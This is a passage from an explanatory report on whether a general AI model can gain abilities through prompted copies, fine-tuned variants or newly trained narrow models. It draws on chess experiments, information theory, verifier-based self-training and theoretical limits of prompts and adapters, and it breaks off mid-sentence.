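# Can a Fixed General AI Model Extend Its Abilities Through Specialised Versions of Itself?

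## What is fixed in a general model, and what would count as going beyond it

A general-purpose AI model, such as a language model behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a large neural network that a developer trains on broad data and then offers for many different tasks. Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights normally don't change once the model is in use, even during a very long conversation. But the network is a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. A developer can give a copy one narrow job, train a copy further on one subject, or write code that trains a different network. The model itself can also do these things when it works as an agent, meaning that it can run programs and act over many steps. Whether such specialised versions can do things that the original cannot, and whether the original benefits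 from them, depends partly on experimental results and partly on what "cannot" means.

### What stays put and what varies

Two further limits come with the weights. Each layer of the network processes the output of the one before, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps of computation the model can do in a single pass. The context length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), limits how much text the model can take in at once. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a context of 1,050,000 tokens according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has about a million.

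The model's surroundings can change. The prompt can hold instructions, worked examples or a whole textbook. The model may have tools, such as a search engine or a computer for running code. It may also get more computing time. A model that writes out its reasoning goes through all its layers again for every new token, which loosens the limit that the layers impose. Many copies can also run side by side. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 instances of the model Claude Opus 4.6 to work on one shared body of code. They wrote about 100,000 lines of code for a compiler, a program that translates the C language into machine instructions. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) reports that this took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000. Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* also considers teams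 of this sort.

So a statement about what a model can do is about the model in a particular set-up. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had leading general models play chess against each other, 40 games per pair, without tools or extra training. Each model saw the position and the moves so far but no list of legal moves, and after an illegal move it got three more tries before it forfeited the game. On a rating scale that puts the weakest player at zero, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 1325 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 236, although both were among their developers' best models at the time. Weaker players also made more illegal moves as their games went on. A list of legal moves in the prompt might have saved some of those games without any change to the weights.

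### Three kinds of sub-instance

In this report, a sub-instance is any narrower system that a general model creates or that someone derives from it. For example, a language model that plays chess poorly but is given the task of winning chess games could approach it in three ways.

The easiest specialised version to make is a prompted copy. The model starts another copy of itself with instructions to play chess and do nothing else, perhaps adding notes on openings and a small program that checks whether a move is legal. The copy has the same weights, so if it plays better, the improvement comes from the instructions, the tools or the extra time.

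The model could also make a fine-tuned variant, a copy whose weights it trains further on chess games. This has proved harder than it sounds. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) surveys several attempts, including C1-4B. Its developers took a general model with four billion weights and trained it first on chess puzzles, then with rewards for finding the best move. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports that C1-4B lost all 32 full games it played against chess programs of varying strength.

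The model could also write code that trains a new narrow model, a separate and usually small network that learns only chess. The best-known method is that of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. DeepMind did not release the code, but its papers contain enough detail for others to rebuild the method, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. The rebuilt versions include Leela, which plays chess and Go, and a small one from a university course whose code a reader can understand in an afternoon. A language model could therefore use a known method without inventing anything. *Sable 1.6* (Hogarth, June 2026) presents a chess program with its own trained network, built in about a week, for which Claude wrote the code. Hogarth puts its strength at about 3200 on a standard rating list for chess programs. But Hogarth designed the approach and ran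 the training and testing, so Claude did only part of the work.

The maker is whatever designs, trains or writes the sub-instance. The starting model is the one whose weights a fine-tuned variant inherits. The two can differ, as when a large model fine-tunes a small one that another company released. A new narrow model has no starting model, since its weights begin as random numbers.

### How further training works

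In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies inputs together with the desired outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make those outputs more probable. For chess, these could be positions from master games and the moves the masters chose. Reinforcement learning doesn't require desired outputs. The model makes its own attempts, a verifier scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of whatever the model did in the attempts that scored well. The verifier can be a game's rules, a test suite for code, a proof checker, a person or another model. Nobody has to know the right answer beforehand, as long as the verifier can check whether an answer is right.

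The two methods supply very different amounts of information. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that supervised training yields information in proportion to the number of tokens, while simple reinforcement learning yields about one bit per attempt, roughly whether it worked. One of the company's runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which comes to about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, for a model with eight billion weights. Such a small amount is consistent with the idea that reinforcement learning mostly selects among things the model already does, but doesn't prove it. AlphaZero learned from self-play alone and became stronger than the best engines with hand-written evaluation, so attempts and scores can teach a great deal when there are enough of them and a search procedure improves each attempt.

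Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which is expensive. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Where the network has a weight matrix $W$, the adapted network uses

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant and $A$ and $B$ are two thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds nearly 17 million numbers. With $B$ a single column and $A$ a single row (an adapter of "rank 1"), the addition takes 8,192. Since $W$ itself never changes, one server can hold the general model once and many adapters beside it, and removing an adapter gives back the starting model exactly. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. It falls behind when the dataset holds more than the adapter can store. Equal scores need not mean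 equal networks, however: Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the resulting weight matrices and found that the two methods leave them with very different structures.

Distillation means training one model, the pupil, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The pupil is often smaller, and it will probably end up somewhat worse because it also copies the teacher's mistakes. Using a verifier to remove those mistakes before training makes this less likely.

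None of these methods guarantees a gain. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess network rated about 1890 and variants fine-tuned to imitate individual players. Most of the variants failed to do so because far too few games by any single player exist online. When the developers added a second stage of training, on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, the variants' ratings fell to between 1226 and 1374, well below that of the original network.

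### Better than what?

A claim that a specialised version "can do more" may rest on any of three comparisons. Comparing the version with its starting model shows what the extra training added. Comparing it with the model that made it shows whether a model can produce something better at a task than itself. Comparing the whole system with and without its specialised versions, at equal cost, shows whether making them was worthwhile, since the same money could have paid for longer reasoning or another tool.

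These comparisons can disagree. If a language model with a chess rating of 1500 fine-tunes a small open model from 600 to 1300, the variant has improved by 700 points but is still weaker than its maker. If the language model instead trains a chess network that plays at 2500, the network easily beats its maker. But if the maker could have downloaded Stockfish, a free chess engine far stronger than any human, it gained nothing by training its own. If downloads are not allowed, the verdict depends on how many games there are to play, because the compute used for training is wasted on a single game but is tiny per game when spread over a hundred thousand.

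Queen, a system built by Bhaskar and colleagues, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. It has about four billion weights, plays chess and explains its moves in English. It joins a small general language model, which had little or no chess training, to a chess network from the Leela project. New connecting layers pass the chess network's internal signals to the language model. The researchers first trained the connection on questions about positions, such as which pieces can give check. They then distilled from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, by having it write explanations for 15,000 positions, discarding those with illegal or bad moves, and training Queen on the rest.

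In each of seven more rounds, Queen analysed about 400,000 positions and the replies to its top three moves, another language model merged these analyses into one text, and Queen trained on the result. Stockfish served as the verifier, removing analyses that had led to a worse move and supplying a better move when all three of Queen's candidates were mistakes.

| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
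| The Leela chess network alone | 2987 |
| Queen after all seven rounds | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| Queen after training on Sol's explanations only | 1782 |
| The same, but with the board as text and no chess network | 514 (lost every game) |

The chess network's figure comes from Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026), and the others come from Bhaskar and colleagues. Each rating rests on only 32 games, and Queen's fell by about 100 points between two rounds before rising again, so small differences mean little. But a lead of 626 points over Sol is large, corresponding to winning about 97% of the time.

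The trained language model became much stronger at chess than Sol, but Sol played a minor part in this. Three researchers designed the system, and Sol only wrote the first examples, which turned out to be unnecessary. When the researchers replaced them with template sentences built from Stockfish's old hand-written scoring rules, the first version reached 2115 instead of 1782, and three rounds later it still led, by 2497 to 2346. The chess strength came from Leela and Stockfish. The 514 is a rough guide to how much the language model could have learned without Leela, because the researchers ran that test only at the first stage and not after seven rounds.

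Queen plays nearly 300 points below the Leela network inside it. If the aim were only to win games, a general model would do better by calling Leela as a tool and playing its recommended moves than by consulting Queen. Queen's purpose is explanation, but its explanations scored 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess concepts, while Sol's scored 3.61. Sol was the judge, which is not ideal because it was marking its own work. Both general models in the table are also a little dated, and their successors may play better.

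### Surfacing an ability and adding one

A variant that clearly outperforms the starting model may do things the starting model never could (adding), or it may do reliably what the starting model already did occasionally (surfacing). Researchers usually distinguish the two with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

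$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p = 0.02$, one try succeeds 2% of the time, and at least one of ten tries succeeds about 18% of the time. With 64 tries the chance is $1 - 0.98^{64}$, or about 73%. Now suppose someone fine-tunes the model and the variant is right 70% of the time on the first try. This gain isn't evidence that training added an ability, because the starting model could already reach 73% with 64 tries and some way to pick out the correct answer. Training may only have made the correct answer come first. That is still valuable, since one try takes a sixty-fourth of the compute and most tasks come without a way to pick out the correct answer.

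The same 2% average can arise in two ways. A model might have a 2% chance on every problem, which gives it a pass@64 of 73%. Or it might always solve two problems in a hundred and never any of the others, which leaves its pass@64 at 2%. A variant that gets 70% of the problems right has surfaced existing abilities if it came from the first model, but must have added many new ones if it came from the second. Experimenters therefore compare variants with starting models at many values of k. For the same reason, scores obtained with different numbers of tries shouldn't be compared directly. The fine-tuned model ChessLLM, which *Generalization or Memorization?* also discusses, reached its rating of 1530 with pass@10 sampling, a more generous test than one answer per position.

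The definition of adding has to say "within any practical number of tries", because a model that typed at random would produce a perfect game of chess if it had enough tries. What is practical depends on the budget. A less obvious difficulty is that whether something counts as adding can depend on how large a piece of work one looks at.

Suppose a model finds a good enough move half of the time, in a game that takes 40 good moves in a row to win. It will win about once in a trillion attempts. If training raises its success rate on each move from 50% to 98%, it will win about 45% of games. This training counts as adding an ability if we measure whole games, since nobody can sample a trillion of them. It also counts as surfacing an existing ability if we measure single moves, since the original model would have found a good move within seven tries more than 99% of the time.

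Which one matters in practice depends on whether the verifier can check each step or only the final result. If an engine could check every move, the untrained model could take up to seven tries at each and would complete the game about 73% of the time, using at most 280 samples. If the only feedback is the result at the end, the model has almost no chance without training. The same distinction applies to long proofs and large programs, where a checker for intermediate steps may or may not exist.

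### What a system can do by building something else

Pass@k measures what a model can do by itself, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a system's direct reach. Its indirect reach also includes what it can do by first building something else. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes minds that are faster than human ones, groups of many smaller minds, and minds of higher quality. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, their direct reach differs because each is especially good at different tasks, but their indirect reach is the same because each could eventually bring about the others. Bookpill, another summary of the book, adds the condition that a system must be sufficiently skilled at improving intelligence, which lets it develop new mental modules as it needs them.

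Grandmaster play is outside the direct reach of the language model that plays poor chess, but within its indirect reach if it can write and run the training code. Chess is close to the easiest case, because the rules determine who won, a game takes moments to simulate, and the training recipe is public. Judging a research plan is harder, because no rule determines whether the plan is good, and carrying it out a million times would take too much time and money. Bostrom's claim depends mostly on the phrases "in the end" and "sufficient skill", so it gives little indication of what a particular model can build with a given amount of money and time.

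Bostrom's terms centre on one system and what it can reach, whereas the engineer Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), describes general intelligence as a growing collection of services. Each service performs some kind of task, and one of them is "the service of developing new services". Drexler argues that the collection would keep growing because advances in AI make it possible to automate human tasks bit by bit. The parts of AI research that nobody has automated yet are human tasks, so AI will come to automate those as well, which will speed up the development of new services.

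This doesn't require any single model to rewrite itself. Drexler separates the system that develops a service from the service it produces. A translation program doesn't need to include the system that trained it, and developers can test it thoroughly before release because it doesn't change. The collection of services is what improves. On this view, a fixed general model that trains a chess network adds a service to the collection rather than extending itself. Of the three comparisons, only the one between the system with its sub-instances and the system without them shows whether the addition was a gain. Drexler also expected some steps, such as deciding what kinds of design to search through, to depend on human insight for some time.

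The report came out just before large general language models took off, and more than four years later a critic thought it had missed how they would change the economics. The critic read it as predicting that people would train a separate model from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks that were cheapest to automate. That is wasteful if a good model is very expensive to train. In the critic's made-up example, each task costs $1 trillion to automate separately, whereas a general model costs $999 billion once and then $1 billion for each task it is adapted to. Automating ten tasks would then cost $10 trillion with separate models and about $1.01 trillion with a general one. Nearly all the ability comes from the general model, and the main remaining reason to specialise is that a smaller model is cheaper to run. The specialised models would also all be adapted from the same general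 model, so a fault in it could appear in all of them.

This may be a little unfair to Drexler, who never says that every service needs training from scratch and whose own example, translation, is a narrow service that draws on very broad knowledge. But the critic's picture is a good description of what developers now do. *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026), from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, says that people building an application have no real need to start from nothing, since they can fine-tune one of many capable open models. Drexler's distinction between developing and doing still holds, because a general model can be the starting point for services and also help to develop them.

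The argument that reusing a general model saves training is strongest for tasks that draw on wide knowledge, because teaching that knowledge again for each task would take a lot of computation. It is weak for chess. The Leela network inside Queen can only play chess, and it has 240 million weights, less than a tenth as many as the language model it is paired with. Yet it plays better than every general model that Bhaskar and colleagues tested.

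## Theory: can a system make something more capable than itself?

There is a short argument that no model can make a variant more capable than itself. Ability depends on information about the world, and a variant that learns only from its maker's outputs can't hold more of that information than its maker does. If the argument is right, a general model could gain speed or reliability by making specialised versions of itself, but not new abilities.

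### The argument from information

The claim about information rests on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let $W$ be some fact about the world, $X$ the maker, and $Y$ a variant trained on nothing but the maker's outputs. The fact can then influence the variant only through the maker, and it follows that

$$I(Y;W)\le I(X;W)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Suppose a model finished its training before last night's lottery draw. A variant trained on a million of the model's essays about lotteries will be no better than the model at naming the winning numbers. Randomness in how the model writes the essays doesn't help, because it has nothing to do with the draw.

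The theorem is undisputed, but it applies only when the variant learns from its maker and nothing else. A verifier that has access to the winning lottery numbers adds outside information when it marks guesses right or wrong, so a variant trained on the accepted guesses can gain information its maker lacked. In a lottery where players pick six numbers out of 49, there are about 14 million possible tickets, so checking one guess yields less than two millionths of a bit on average, compared with a full bit for a guess that has an even chance of being right. This is one reason to expect training with a verifier to work best on tasks the model already manages some of the time.

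### When computation is what is missing

The other premise, that ability depends on information about the world, fails for chess. The rules fit on a page, and they determine the best move in every position. Someone who knows them lacks no information about perfect play, in the theorem's sense, but still can't play perfectly because working out the consequences would take far too long. AlphaZero reached superhuman play from the rules by computation alone.

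Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the puzzle to an assumption in classical information theory, which is that the observer has unlimited computing power. To such an observer, a description of AlphaZero's training method and the finished network amount to nearly the same thing, since one follows from the other. To anyone else they are very different. The researchers therefore define information relative to an observer with a time limit $T$. Among all programs $P$ that can make predictions about the data $X$ within that limit, they take the one that minimises

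$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions, which is small if the predictions are good. The length of the program with the smallest total is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that this observer can learn from it. The second term measures what still looks random to the observer.

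Computation can increase either quantity. A pseudorandom generator turns a short seed, say 256 bits, into a million digits that look random to an observer without the time to crack the generator. Such data contain almost no structure to learn. Finzi and colleagues looked for data with more structure using cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each on or off, in which a fixed rule sets every cell's next state from its own state and its two neighbours' states. They applied a rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models soon predicted rule 15 perfectly, since there was little to learn, and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short and take equally long to run, so the amount of learnable structure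 depends on the kind of computation that produced the data.

A network can also learn a procedure that the program that generated its training data never carries out. The researchers' everyday example is a murder mystery. The author may pick a murderer and write the clues to fit, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to work it out from the clues. In the experiment, a program draws a random table of probabilities for which of eight symbols comes next, given the current one, and uses it to write a sequence of 512 symbols. The model is given the sequence and only part of the table. The trained models learned to use the part they were given and to estimate the rest from the symbols so far, a step the generating program never performs because it has the full table.

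So a general model could write a short simulator, train a network on its output, and get a network containing something that neither the simulator nor the model had in usable form. That something may not be useful, because, as Finzi and colleagues stress, epiplexity counts all structure, relevant or not. In one test, they trained networks on the same chess games written in two ways, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first made prediction harder and gave higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the networks trained this way were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles.

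The argument from information therefore holds for lottery numbers and fails for chess. Most work that people want done falls in between. A medical diagnosis, for example, requires facts that a model either has or lacks, and inferences from those facts that more computation could improve.

### Von Neumann on machines that build machines

The mathematician John von Neumann considered a more general version of the question in the late 1940s. Machine tools usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things reproduce without loss of complexity and sometimes evolve into more complicated forms. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his answer, which is that automata below a critical size can build only simpler automata, while those above it can build others as complicated as themselves or more so. He had no exact definition of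 "complication" but described it as "the potentiality to do things".

His design has a part that builds whatever a tape describes and a part that copies the tape. If the tape describes the whole machine, the machine builds a duplicate and gives it a copy of the tape. If the tape also describes one more component, the offspring has that component and passes it on, so it is more complicated than its parent. The parent can build a component it lacks because it only has to follow the instructions on the tape.

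This shows that a maker can be less complex than what it makes, but it doesn't explain where a better description comes from. In evolution, random changes to the description produce candidates, and survival tests them. A language model that writes training code has an advantage over evolution because it can use published methods, but it also needs a way to tell whether the result is an improvement.

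Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models face a comparable threshold in introspection, which they define as a system's ability to obtain a sufficiently complete description of itself, simulate it and modify it. They judge that current models can do this only partially. This ability seems relevant to a model that redesigns itself, but much less relevant to a model that trains a chess network, because that model needs to understand chess networks rather than its own weights. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide, for every possible modification, whether it is an improvement. A maker therefore has to rely on tests for particular tasks, and those tests may be wrong.

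### When a model can check better than it can produce

A model may already contain a usable test. It may be better at judging answers than at producing them, just as many people who couldn't write a good joke can recognise one. If so, it could sample many answers, keep those it judges good, and train a variant on them.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the potential gain the generation-verification gap. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the answers from a model $f$, and let $f_g$ stand for the same answers after a verifier $g$ has filtered them. The gap is

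$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f)$$

For a variant to benefit, the model's answers must vary in quality, the verifier must tend to favour the better ones, and the training must reproduce the filtered answers faithfully. The gap measures the filter's effect before any training. This matters because fine-tuning can raise scores in trivial ways. Some models in the study gained points merely by learning to put their answers in the required format.

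The researchers sampled 128 answers per question from models of the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had the same models judge them. On school mathematics, larger models improved by using their own judgements, but the smallest did not. With a suitable judging method, the gain as a share of the possible improvement rose steadily with the compute used to train the model. On factual questions, models of every size gained almost nothing. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion weights, answered 41% of these questions correctly, and filtering its answers added less than one percentage point. We would expect this from the argument from information, since a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either.

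Of the models tested on small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest benefited from filtering. Qwen-2 72B solved 9% of the puzzles unaided, and filtering raised this by 17 points, while the family's smaller models gained essentially nothing. This result was less expected, because checking a Sudoku is much easier than solving one. An answer that is easy to check in theory may still be too hard for a particular model to check. All these models date from 2024 or before, so the sizes at which self-checking begins to work have probably changed since.

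Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, give a theory of the same process, which they call sharpening. It shifts a model's probability towards the answers that the model itself rates highest. They accept that no such process can create information, but it can make hidden knowledge easier to reach. In the simplest version, the model's rating of an answer is the probability it assigns to the whole answer. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer is hard, because picking the most likely word at each step can lead to an unlikely sentence. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and kept the most probable one, which often beat picking the most likely word at each step. Training a model on answers chosen in this way built some of the improvement into its weights.

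Sharpening also has a proven limit. If a method only samples answers from the starting model and looks up their probabilities, the number of samples it needs in the worst case grows roughly in proportion to the average of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives to its best answer. Sharpening is therefore practical when $p$ is one in fifty but hopeless when it is one in a billion. Methods that explore unusual answers can do better, but only when the problem has a structure they can exploit. The "best" answer is also the one the model itself rates highest, so sharpening a model that is confidently wrong makes it wrong more often.

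### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 180 of the 200 correct ones and 240 of the 800 wrong ones. Of the 420 accepted answers, 43% are correct. If a variant learns to reproduce the accepted answers exactly, it will be right 43% of the time.

In general, if the model is right with probability $p$ and the verifier accepts correct answers at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $b$, the variant is right with probability $p'$, where

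$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $a/b$, which here is three. The odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4 and then to 9:4, which takes the success rate from 20% to 43% and then to 69%. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has $a/b=1$ and leaves the odds unchanged. If the model never finds a correct answer, the odds stay at zero however good the verifier is. The 20% must therefore be the model's chance of success on each question, not the share of questions it always solves.

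The formula predicts near-perfection after a few more rounds only because it assumes that the verifier's mistakes fall at random each time. Real verifiers make the same mistakes repeatedly. For example, a test suite that never tries an empty file will miss every crash that an empty file causes. Suppose the verifier always accepts the same 30% of wrong answers and the same 90% of correct ones, and always rejects the rest. After one round, the variant produces only answers that this verifier accepts, so further rounds filter out nothing.

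| Round of training | Mistakes fall at random | Same mistakes every time | Accepts right and wrong equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 20% |
| 2 | 69% | 43% | 20% |
| 3 | 87% | 43% | 20% |

Real cases lie somewhere between the first two columns. When Song and colleagues repeated the process on mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, in both large and small models. The variants also did worse than their starting models on pass@k when $k$ was large. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that the model rejected rare correct answers, which then disappeared from the training data. In the example, the variant with the persistent verifier likewise permanently loses a tenth of the original correct answers.

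A different verifier can restart the gains because it makes different mistakes. Song and colleagues also had models judge each other's answers, and found that the gap grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the model being judged. This favours having a large general model check the work of a small fine-tuned variant over having a small specialist supervise a large model, unless the specialist has some advantage such as access to test results.

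### Does self-training need something outside itself?

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that training on one's own outputs supplies no direction of improvement. If a variant $R$ learns to imitate samples from a model $Q$, its expected loss is

$$H(Q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R)$$

$H(Q)$ is the randomness of the model's outputs, which training the variant can't change. The other term measures how far the variant differs from the model. Its minimum is zero, when the two are identical, so perfect self-imitation gives back the same model. Imperfect self-imitation can give a worse one. In a simple case where each generation copies the frequencies in $N$ samples from the last, diversity shrinks on average by a factor of $1-1/N$ per generation. With 1,000 samples, about 37% of it is left after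 1,000 generations. This is a simplified form of model collapse.

They conclude that sustained self-improvement needs two things that imitation lacks. The first is evaluation by something other than the model's own outputs, such as a proof checker, a measurement or the rules of a game. The second, which they call symbolic model synthesis, is building explicit programs, equations or causal models, working out what these predict, and testing the predictions. They define this requirement by function, so a neural network that does these things meets it, despite the word "symbolic".

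This is weaker than the claim for which Zenil is often cited, that self-training must degenerate if the share of outside data shrinks towards zero. The current paper corrects that claim as too strong. Suppose each generation mixes in a share $\alpha_t$ of data from a fixed outside source. If $\alpha_t$ is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the model's original error is left after 99 generations, and the error continues towards zero. If $\alpha_t$ is 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The error shrinks to zero if the sum of the shares grows without limit, and otherwise some of it remains. Zenil and colleagues also reject the idea that a preference for short programs gets around the data processing inequality. In their view, such a preference helps a learner with limited computing power find structure that its data already contained.

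Experiments on small artificial problems tested both requirements. One of 11,250 possible hidden rules generated a sequence of bits, and a program had to work out how the sequence continued. When the program saw eight bits and then added its own predictions to the evidence, its accuracy after 14 rounds was 53.8%, barely better than guessing. When each round instead revealed one true bit from a random place in the sequence, accuracy reached 99.0%. When the program chose which bit to see, it reached 100%. All three versions agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so a program could not tell that it was failing by checking itself against that evidence.

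The striking contrast is close to inevitable, because identifying one rule out of 11,250 takes at most 13.5 bits of information, and the successful versions received 14 true bits on top of the first eight. The experiment shows that answers help, but it doesn't show that an independent judge of the model's own proposals would help as much.

A second experiment kept the evidence fixed at 16 bits and let programs search through increasing numbers of candidate rules. A small neural network trained only to predict the next bit got 54.4% of the continuation right. Averaging the predictions of every rule that fitted the evidence got 74.8%. This supports the point about computation, because only the amount of searching changed. But the researchers had given a large hint by supplying a list of candidates that included the true rule. Favouring shorter programs, as the theory recommends, got 65.4%,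 which was worse than treating all the candidates equally.

The results on sharpening bear most directly on the argument of Zenil and colleagues. When a model filters its own answers, variants trained on the filtered answers improve, even without an outside evaluator. The identity calculation doesn't rule this out, because the filter changes what the variant imitates. But the gains stop after a few rounds, which fits the narrower claim that self-training alone can't *sustain* improvement. Zenil and colleagues say a system would refute them if it kept making externally confirmed discoveries in changing fields without independent evaluation or anything that works like model-building.

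The conclusion may rule out little in practice. The paper acknowledges that game-playing programs, coding agents that run tests, and theorem provers all have outside evaluation. It also counts the Fable and Astra models among the systems that already combine neural networks with explicit model-building. The argument therefore applies to a closed loop without outside evaluation, which few developers would choose to run. It is more worrying where outside tests are scarce and a developer has the model evaluate itself to save money.

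### How far the verifier sets the limit

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), the largest survey of this field, focuses on verifiers, the signals used to check whether a system has improved. It covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to July 2026 and ranks these signals. Proof checkers and other formal verifiers come first, because they never accept an invalid proof. Running a program against tests comes next, though a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. Below that are trained judges, including other language models, whose accuracy is limited by their training. A model's confidence in its own answers comes last. Researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement with higher-ranked signals, though Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law.

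In the Mirror Loop study, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work ten times without outside feedback. The amount that changed from one version to the next fell by 55%, and the revisions mostly reworded what was already there. Adding a single verification step in the third round increased the amount of change again. On model collapse, the survey finds that closed loops degrade, but that no practical system has to use one. It also finds that nobody has established how little outside evidence is enough to prevent collapse.

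Three qualifications apply. Nearly three-quarters of the papers appeared in 2026, too recently for others to have tested many of their claims, and one person classified them. A good verifier also isn't always sufficient. The survey describes a reinforcement learning run on code in which performance rose and then collapsed even though the tests were sound. Finally, the ranking takes the goal as given. A system can have an excellent verifier for a question that is no longer worth asking, and a verifier such as a proof checker can't detect that.

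Chen and colleagues also suggest that the most lasting gains in mature self-improving systems may come from procedures that the systems have checked and stored. The collection of tools would then grow quickly while the underlying model improves much more slowly. A fixed general model that builds up a library of tested sub-instances would fit this description well. The survey presents this account as one reading of the evidence and leaves open whether faster, self-reinforcing growth is a more accurate one.

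### What prompts, adapters and layers can express

The form of a sub-instance limits what it can do, even with good feedback and plenty of computation. A prompt, a small adapter and a new network have different limits, and theorists have worked out some of these exactly.

The number of layers limits both prompted copies and fine-tuned variants. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) studies transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. It proves that a single pass through one can compute only what a circuit with a fixed number of layers of simple counting gates can, however long the input is. On a standard assumption in complexity theory, no such circuit can work out where five cups end up after a list of rearrangements if the list can be arbitrarily long. Fine-tuning changes the weights but adds no layers, so it can't remove this limit. A new narrow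 model can have more layers, which raises the limit.

Writing out the steps removes this limit. If the model notes the position of the cups after each instruction, it has to handle only one rearrangement per pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a number of written steps proportional to the input length is enough for problems like the cups. If the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for a practical algorithm. A prompted copy that is allowed to write at length may therefore solve problems that no fine-tuned variant can solve in one pass.

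This also limits what training can make faster. Huang and colleagues note that sharpening condenses parallel work, such as sampling 50 answers and choosing one, into a model that gives the chosen answer at once. Work that must happen in sequence can't in general be condensed this way.

*Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that there is a single transformer of fixed size that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt and enough room to write out its steps. This means that prompting is Turing complete, with the prompt working like a program and the transformer like the computer that runs it. But the researchers designed the transformer's weights for this purpose, and the theorem doesn't apply to any model that a company has trained. If a task needs an algorithm that nobody knows, the theorem guarantees that a suitable prompt exists but doesn't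 show how to find it.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi reached a much less generous result in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023). In prefix-tuning, the trainer leaves the weights alone and adjusts a set of numbers placed before the input, in effect a prompt made of invented words. A transformer's attention layers combine information from different parts of the input by taking weighted averages. If such a layer would have produced the output $t$ at some position, then with a prefix it produces

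$$t'=(1-\alpha)\,t+\alpha v$$

where $v$ comes from the prefix and $\alpha$ is the share of attention that the prefix takes up. The prefix can shrink the original output and push it in a new direction. It can't change how much attention the layer pays to one word of the input relative to another. The researchers trained a small transformer to sort numbers in ascending order, and no prefix they trained could make it sort in descending order, although ordinary fine-tuning could. When they had trained a transformer on several tasks from the start, a prefix could select any one of them. That looks very much like surfacing without adding.

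The two results are compatible because how much a prompt can do depends on what the network can already do with it, and Qiu and colleagues chose their network while Petrov and colleagues analysed a given one. The formula also describes a single layer, and in a deep network the altered output of one layer can change the attention in the next. Petrov, Torr and Bibi later proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) that for some specially constructed transformers, a prefix is enough to approximate any continuous function.

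Adapters are more powerful. Zeng and Lee, in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023), asked how large a LoRA adapter must be before it can turn one network into another. For simple layered networks, and under mild conditions, it can reproduce any smaller target network exactly if

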